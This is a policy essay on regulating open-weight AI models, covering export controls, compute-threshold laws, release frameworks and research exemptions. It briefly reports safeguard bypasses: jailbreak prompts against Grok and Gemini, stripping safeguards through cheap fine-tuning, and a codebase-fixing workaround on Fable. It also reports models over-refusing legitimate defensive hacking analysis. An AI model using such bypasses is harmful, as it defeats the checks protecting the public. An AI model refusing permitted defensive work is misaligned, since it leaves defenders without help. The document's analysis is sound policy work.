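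SaferAI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused nothing seems to conflict with this. That is probably because SaferAI set technical tasks, and the model refuses mainly when users openly state bad intentions. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of the same hacking tasks that SaferAI couldn't finish testing it, according to The Next Web. Those refusals would have obstructed a defender just as much. Hugging Face had this problem when hosted models refused to analyse the attack on its systems.

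CAISI tested the American models with their providers' filters switched on, but GLM-5.2 had only the safeguards in its weights. The comparison therefore shows what users of each model would encounter, not just how well each company trained its model. An American model released openly would lose those filters too. CAISI also tried only prompts, so its results are a minimum estimate of how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

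Safeguards on closed models fail as well. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of prompts that reliably got past the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But those companies can block the prompts once they learn of them.

### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. In August 2026 it took more care with GLM-5.3, whose hacking abilities were much stronger, and delayed the weights by two weeks to test the model and strengthen its controls, according to Axios. Later that year it published a framework for open releases with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. In it, Tse and colleagues set risk thresholds by considering four dimensions together:

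- *Deployment environment* covers where people use the model, for what, and under whose rules and supervision.
- *Threat source* covers who or what might cause harm, from ordinary users to organisations with as much money and expertise as a developer. It also includes accidents.
- *Enabling capability* is what the model makes possible. For an open model, this means what the most capable attacker could get out of it after changing it.
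- *Societal resilience* is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover, for example through better cybersecurity or checks on DNA orders.

A release crosses the threshold when the first three dimensions together create more risk than the fourth can offset. An open model should therefore reach the threshold at a lower level of ability than a closed one, since more people can use and modify it and nobody supervises them. Its developer also can't count on attackers being unskilled, because one expert team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for everyone to download.

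The framework sorts models into three zones. A developer can openly release a model in the green zone if even a maliciously altered version would pose an acceptable risk. The developer should restrict or stage access to a model in the yellow zone, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, and suspend the release of a model in the red zone.

A leading developer of open models has accepted in writing that some models should stay closed. But the framework is voluntary and calls for an overall judgement instead of a formula, so a company that wants to release a model has wide discretion to conclude that it may. The fourth dimension is especially hard to apply because weights posted online reach every country at once, and a threshold that suits a country with good hospitals and well-defended networks may be too high for its neighbours. The framework also leaves out the risk that people lose control of AI, on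 the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes this worse.

### Testing defences on open models

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open models and sort them into five groups. The last column of the table is a judgement about what most of the work in each group requires.

| Group | What researchers want to learn | What they need |
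|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which harms filtering prevents, and whether it works in other languages and larger models | Public data and enough computing to train new models |
| Tamper-resistant training | How to make safeguards survive changes to the weights | Open models to defend and attack |
| Tampering tests | How dangerous a model could become in an attacker's hands | The weights of that model |
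| Staged release | What limited access can reveal before full release | A developer willing to release in stages |
| Tracing | Where altered copies spread and which model they came from | Public models and their derivatives |

Much of this work would be difficult without open models. Even the *Deep Ignorance* team, which trained its own models, used Llama 3.3 to build its filter, copied the design of EleutherAI's Pythia and published its models for others to attack. Casper and colleagues add that DeepSeek's release of R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model near the frontier. A broad restriction on publishing weights would therefore slow this research, which might eventually make the restriction unnecessary.

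Supporters of limits can reply that these researchers rarely need the newest and most capable model. The *Deep Ignorance* models were deliberately modest, and the largest GRAM model had 5 billion weights. A rule covering only the most dangerous new models would have stopped neither study. Researchers could also keep testing defences on the many capable models that people have already downloaded, without adding to the risk to the public.

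This reply is more convincing about inventing a defence than about showing that the defence protects a much larger model. More capable models tend to learn from fewer examples, so a filter that lets a few harmful documents through might be good enough for a small model but fail for a large one. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous ability between a model with safeguards and the same model without them grows with size. Someone therefore has to test the defence on the large model itself.

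That can happen before a public release. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* lists full-access audits and filtering of the training data among the most important measures available. (The institute helped run the *Deep Ignorance* study, so its view of filtering isn't independent.) In a full-access audit, outsiders receive the weights before the public does and can try to make the model as dangerous as possible. If developers allowed such audits, a limit on releasing the most capable models would do little harm to this research. Without the audits, outsiders would have to trust the developer's claim that its safeguards work at full size.

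## What legal restrictions would reach and what they have done so far

A government could require audits like these before a developer publishes a model, or ban some releases. The United States has tried to control the spread of software before. Until the late 1990s, it regulated strong encryption much as it regulated weapons.

### Cryptography in the 1990s

In the early 1990s encryption software was on the US Munitions List, along with tanks and missiles, and anyone who wanted to send it abroad needed a licence from the State Department. Americans could use whatever they liked at home. For export, officials usually approved only weak products with 40-bit keys, so Netscape made one version of its browser for North America, with 128-bit keys, and a weaker one for everyone else. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. In 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley,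 found one in three and a half hours with about 250 computers. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key would have taken the same machines

3.5 hours × 2⁸⁸ ≈ 10²³ years.

Putting a program on the internet counted as exporting it, because foreigners could download it. Prosecutors investigated the programmer Phil Zimmermann for about three years after his encryption program PGP spread abroad. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, sued because he feared that teaching foreign students about encryption software would break the law. But printed books were exempt. The State Department let Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* leave the country but refused a licence for a disk containing the code printed in it. Zimmermann's supporters later printed PGP's source code as books, shipped them to Europe and scanned them there.

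In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, asked officials whether he could publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it. They told him that he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled that source code was speech, and an appeals court upheld the decision by two votes to one in May 1999. The majority objected that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion, set no firm deadline and allowed no adequate court review. They protected source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but stressed that they were not holding that all software is speech.

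The ruling never became a binding precedent because the court withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the government relaxed its rules to let people publish encryption source code if they notified the government. That April, a different appeals court ruled in Junger's case that the First Amendment protects source code, but left room for regulation. Commercial pressure mattered at least as much as the lawsuits. Online shops needed strong encryption, and researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries, so the controls cost American companies sales without keeping encryption from foreigners.

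The weak versions left users vulnerable long after the rules changed. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted export-grade encryption, and that an attacker could make modern browsers use it. The victims included Americans, whom the controls were supposed to protect.

Supporters of open models often cite this history. It applies quite well to a ban on weights that are already public, because copies cross borders easily, foreign alternatives exist, and only law-abiding researchers would comply. It applies much less well to limits on unreleased models. A programmer could rebuild Snuffle from Bernstein's paper, but rebuilding a leading model from a paper takes enormous computing power, so a government can control the few companies that train one. Exporting a model's weights as a book wouldn't work either, because Muse Spark Open would fill more than 500 million pages at two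 characters per byte and 3,000 characters per page.

Encryption is also mainly a defence, while some abilities of AI models are useful for attack. People can read source code to learn how a program works, which was central to Bernstein's case, but they can't read weights that way. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but still recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system. By the reasoning in Bernstein's case, those protections would include clear criteria, short deadlines and quick access to a court.

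### Laws based on computing power

Most AI rules so far have used the computing power that went into training to decide which models to cover. For a language model, a common approximation is

operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens.

Apertus 1.5, with 8 billion weights and about 19 trillion tokens, comes to

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (19 × 10¹²) ≈ 9 × 10²³ operations.

| Rule | Threshold in operations | Main requirement | Outcome |
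|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | 10²⁶, and more than $100 million in training costs | Safety plan, audits, ability to shut the model down | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| US export rule of January 2025 | 10²⁶, closed models only | Licence to send the weights to many countries | Dropped in May 2025 |
| EU AI Act, strictest tier | 10²⁵ | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports | In force |
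| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Published safety framework and incident reports | In force |

SB 1047, introduced by state senator Scott Wiener, would have let California's attorney general sue a developer whose failure to take reasonable care led to a disaster, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage. Open developers objected mainly that they could be liable for changes to their models that they had no way to prevent. The original developer would have remained responsible for a covered model unless someone else spent at least $10 million fine-tuning it.

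Fei-Fei Li, who created ImageNet, argued that this would discourage companies from releasing models and so deprive universities of the ones they study. Researchers at the University of California made similar objections in an open letter. Li also criticised the shutdown requirement, although the final text limited it to copies under the developer's control. No university was close to spending $100 million on a model, so academics would have lost access only if companies like Meta had stopped releasing theirs. Other academics, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, supported the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it partly because it covered only the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to disclose more but doesn't stop them from releasing anything.

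The federal government was also undecided. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, reported on models with widely available weights. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting them or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence on risks, compare it with agreed thresholds and keep the ability to act on the results. President Biden had requested the report in an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

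A week before Biden left office, his administration issued an export rule that covered the weights of the most powerful closed models and exempted every model with published weights. A closed model was also exempt if it was less powerful than the best open one, so each strong open release would have narrowed the rule. Officials thought the benefits of open models outweighed the risks for the time being. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. The rule would have protected closed weights from foreign competitors but hardly affected outside researchers, who didn't have those weights.

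The European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some of its duties. Their developers don't have to write technical documentation for regulators and business customers, but they must still publish a summary of the training data and follow a copyright policy. A model qualifies only if its licence lets anyone use, modify and share it. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence that requires large users to negotiate a separate agreement doesn't meet this condition, so Muse Spark Open probably wouldn't qualify.

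The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk". The law presumes this above 10²⁵ operations, though a developer can contest it and the Commission can also designate smaller models. An open developer above the line has to test the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents, but it may still publish the weights. The threshold misses some important models. DeepSeek's V3, the model on which R1 was built, used 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about

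6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

a third of the threshold.

The law also does little to restrict people who modify an open model. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District who argues against restriction, points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that removing safeguards takes almost no computing power. He cites an experiment that used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to undo a closed model's safeguards with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents.

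### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

The best example of a government suddenly withdrawing a model concerns closed models. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which had safeguards against hacking, and Mythos 5, a more capable model for selected users. Three days later the Commerce Department told the company it needed an export licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. US export law has long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner in America as an export to that person's country. Applying this rule to people who only send prompts to a hosted model was new. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the State Department and the National Security Council, called the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

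Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards by asking it to read a codebase and fix the flaws. The company replied that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that if the government applied this standard for recalling a model to everyone, it would stop nearly all new releases.

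Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had flagged the problem. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, organised a letter of protest, which had 126 signatures when SC Media reported on it. The signatories argued that finding and fixing flaws in code was defensive work, and that a Chinese open model, Kimi 2.7, could do it too. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls*, a statement by a group that organises public tests of AI systems, added that many open-source maintainers are not American citizens and had come to rely on AI to fix flaws before attackers used them.

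Zack Korman, who co-founded a security start-up, called the letter's claims contradictory. He said most defenders could not use the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos models anyway, because the company reserved them for about 200 organisations. The letter described those abilities as "not uniquely good". Davi Ottenheimer, who also opposed the order, criticised some signatories who had earlier presented the abilities as a serious threat.

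The government allowed selected partners to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Fable was available worldwide the next day. In a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), she and four other Democratic senators complained that the company and the government had settled the matter out of public view. They asked for published criteria, notice to companies and a way to appeal, much as the judges in Bernstein's case had. The senators also worried that unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models, and mentioned that a Chinese laboratory's share price had roughly doubled after the suspension. The rise is evidence of what investors expected, but not of how many customers switched.

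Researchers in the middle of an experiment on Fable lost access to the model within hours and did not know when they would get it back. If Anthropic had published the weights, the order could not have stopped anyone who already had a copy from using it. This is the strongest practical argument for open weights as a protection against arbitrary government action. For the same reason, a government that was right about a danger would want to act before the weights were published.

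### The federal review and open models

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the order to Anthropic, Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary pre-release review of the most advanced models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) explains that the government can get access up to 30 days before release. The executive order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the article describes the system as licensing in practice. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration, and companies had just seen the order to Anthropic.

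*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that the review apparently excludes American and Chinese open-weight models. MacCarthy attributes this partly to lobbying by Nvidia and an association of smaller technology companies. We can't be certain of the terms because the administration has not published them. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) called for their release in a coalition letter, with signatories from the consumer group Public Citizen to the free-market R Street Institute. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

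MacCarthy opposes a general ban on open models but thinks the exclusion makes no sense. A closed version of Muse Spark had got into an outside company's systems during a security test, and he asks why the next version should escape the same scrutiny just because Meta planned to publish its weights. People can remove an open model's safeguards, so there is reason to test it with them removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, rather than accept the usual answer that testing the safeguards is pointless.

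He also argues that a ban on models that fail would be enforceable. Most people get weights from websites such as Hugging Face and run large models on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all these companies. He compares the ban to gun control, which works even though some criminals still get guns. The argument is sound for businesses and casual users, but weaker for a determined attacker. Someone leaked Meta's first Llama through a link on a forum, and an attacker who wants only a few answers may be able to run a model on a couple of powerful desktop computers.

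### Measures against Chinese models

Washington has considered stronger measures against Chinese models than against open models in general. In June 2026 a panel of federal agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Commerce Department's Entity List. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the administration had still not acted by mid-October.

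The Entity List mainly restricts what people may send to a listed company, so it could make it harder for a laboratory to buy American chips and software. Downloading a file that the company has published is different, and banning the use of published weights would take another legal instrument. SiliconANGLE, however, describes an earlier version of this plan as an effective ban on American companies using the models without a licence. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025 under its older name, Zhipu, and Hugging Face, an American company, still used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in.

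Financial sanctions might be that instrument. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said they are "on the table", and that the debate has also included making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. However, since 1988 the law behind most US sanctions has barred the president from using it to block the flow of "informational materials". Federal judges relied partly on this limit in 2020 when they stopped an attempt to ban TikTok. Whether published weights count as informational materials is untested.

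On 20 November 2026 two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into Chinese open models. The report's foreword (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) compares the models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The government warned about that equipment in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees also argue that China's developers are giving away strong hacking tools, because anyone can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model for a few thousand dollars.

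The companies' evidence suggests that dependence on Chinese models varies widely. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs versions of Qwen on American servers to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that one of them would take six months to replace, but that it could drop most of the others almost at once. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer. Anysphere had built its Composer 2 coding model on a Moonshot AI model, but this became public only when an independent developer recognised it.

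The committees made 12 recommendations, including a ban on using Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, but they did not recommend a general ban. They also want an American programme to build open models, a list of the AI models inside each product, and systematic tests of Chinese models (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) describes a similar earlier bill, which would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

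Zhou describes two proposals that go further. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. A section of the Senate's defence bill would ban the Defense Department from using models from ten named Chinese companies. The ban would also cover *derivative models*, those whose weights or training outputs come substantially from a banned model. Since most new derivatives start from Qwen, an American university's model might count as Chinese under that definition because of its starting weights, or because its developers had trained it on Qwen's answers.

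Other rules could reduce the supply of Chinese open models without banning them. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) covers a November rule that restricts remote use of advanced American chips. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* adds that American companies are trying to stop Chinese ones from training on their models' answers. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers publish weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are the most obvious chokepoint because a chip can be in only one place at a time.

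### The bills before Congress in December

Three broader bills would apply to advanced models from any country: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December.

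The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for a model's unintended actions against other people.

Schiff's bill is closest to the licensing system in Bernstein's case. The number of open models it stopped would depend largely on whether officials tested them with their safeguards removed. Liability raises a problem that also troubled critics of SB 1047, which is that someone may have altered an open model before it caused damage. Developers might accept responsibility for the version they published, but few would accept it for every version that strangers made later.

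### China between openness and control

American rules can restrict the use of Chinese models in the United States, but only the Chinese government can stop Chinese companies from releasing them. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in AI, which many people took as a promise that the releases would continue. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi also called for security and "controllability" in the same speech, and concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance these with openness.

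Open releases spread Chinese technology around the world and undercut expensive American services. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead China to stop allowing these releases, because the authorities already monitor the platforms where people would have to organise. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible trigger, although officials evidently found the risk from GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. The House committees cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

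Scientists outside China therefore can't assume that new versions of Qwen will keep being released, whatever the US government does. If releases stopped, they could keep using the models they had already downloaded, but these would gradually fall behind closed models. American, European and non-profit open models are useful alternatives in case either government cuts off access to Qwen.

### Who would lose access

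Gomes makes the most general argument that restrictions would displace risks. He expects people who lose access to use unapproved tools, depend more on foreign cloud services or turn to suppliers outside Western regulation. In each case the authorities would see less of what people do with AI.

His evidence comes from other kinds of restriction. US prosecutors broke up a network that in a few months had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. In a survey of 302 heads of cybersecurity, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden AI tools. These cases show that people evade bans, but not how many would keep using a forbidden model or whether more harm would follow. Buying a smuggled chip takes money and trouble, while an illegal copy of a model costs almost nothing, so people might evade a ban on weights more than either of his examples suggests.

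Whether a leaky ban is still worthwhile depends on who obeys it. Suppose that a ban on a published model stops 95% of its lawful use but only 30% of its harmful use. If lawful use was worth B and harmful use cost H, the ban does more good than harm when

0.30 × H > 0.95 × B, or H > 3.2 × B.

If lawful users can switch to another model that provides 80% of the benefit, they lose only 0.19 × B, and the ban is worthwhile once H exceeds 0.63 × B. A limit imposed before publication works better because attackers have no copies. The table gives the harm that would justify each measure, as a multiple of the benefit, assuming that a limit before publication stops 95% of both kinds of use.

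| Measure | No good substitute | Substitute with 80% of the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Ban after publication | 3.2 | 0.63 |
| Limit before publication | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The percentages are illustrative, but the ranking holds whenever criminals are better than lawful users at evading a ban. The table also supports Gomes's point that the effect of a restriction depends largely on the alternatives people have.

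Under a US ban on Chinese weights, American companies, universities and hosting sites would lose lawful access, while users in other countries would keep it. Criminals in America could still get the files from foreign sites. An article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open models would turn the rest of the world towards Chinese ones, because most governments, universities and start-ups can't afford to build leading models. That would probably happen if Washington stopped all American open releases, but it is much less likely if a rule affected only a few dangerous models and left good American ones available. Another article in Just Security warns that export controls on open models would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads one, which would end open access in the usual sense.

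Regulators would lose less information than the displacement argument implies, because they already can't see what people do with models on their own computers. But they can see a lot about how models spread. Hugging Face publishes download counts, often records which model a new one was built from, and can remove a malicious file when someone reports it. If Americans turned to Chinese hosting sites or private file sharing, this information would become much harder to collect. A ban would also give companies a reason to hide where their models came from. Airbnb and DoorDash gave the committees detailed answers about models they were allowed to use.

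### What a ban would remove from research

No one has counted how much American safety research depends on Chinese weights, but the earlier figures allow a rough estimate. The main machine learning conferences accepted 999 safety papers in 2026 before NeurIPS, and about 48% of safety papers since 2019 were on subjects that usually need weights. Scientists who use one family of open models choose a Chinese one about 60% of the time. If a third of the papers involve American institutions, the number affected is

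999 × 0.48 × 0.60 × 0.33 ≈ 95.

The American share is an assumption, and safety researchers may choose different models from other scientists. With a Chinese share between 40% and 70% and an American share between 25% and 45%, the result ranges from about 50 to 150 papers. The full-year figure would be higher, and including preprints and company reports would raise it further.

Most of these projects would probably survive in some form. A team testing a new interpretability method can often use Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss or Ai2's OLMo instead. Switching would still take time because researchers would have to rebuild their tools, and they could no longer compare new results directly with earlier ones on Qwen. But American models can't replace Chinese ones in research on the Chinese models themselves. If Qwen contained a hidden trigger, American scientists would need its weights to find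 it, and they would especially want to find it if Airbnb's customers or foreign hospitals relied on the model.

### Exemptions that could work for researchers

The easiest exemption to use would depend on what people do with a model and require no application. American copyright rules have had an exemption like this since 2016, which lets people bypass digital locks on devices they lawfully own to look for security flaws in good faith. A similar rule for AI could let anyone download, test and modify a banned model, as long as they didn't build it into a product or offer it as a service. Criminals might claim to be researchers, but they can get published weights anyway, so the exemption would add little risk.

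Several details would determine whether it worked in practice:

- *It has to cover the websites that host the weights.* Permission to study a file is of little use if no American site may supply it.
- *It has to cover publication.* Other teams need the modified models and interpretability tools to check a result, and these may count as derivatives.
- *It can't depend on nationality.* Many AI researchers at American universities come from abroad, and the order to Anthropic affected even the company's own foreign employees.
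- *It has to reach independent researchers.* The exception for security research in the China FIREWALL Act applies to a ban on government use, so it wouldn't protect a student or volunteer under a wider ban.

The EU's AI Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. This helps a university training an experimental model, but a company's general-purpose model doesn't qualify just because scientists study it.

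An exemption this broad would be reckless for a dangerous model whose weights have never been public, since one leak would defeat the restriction. For such a model, a government could require the developer to let independently selected researchers study it on secure computers, with a deadline for decisions and a right to appeal rejections. The government would also have to pay for places and computing time, because permission alone wouldn't help a student who can't afford to travel to the company's premises.
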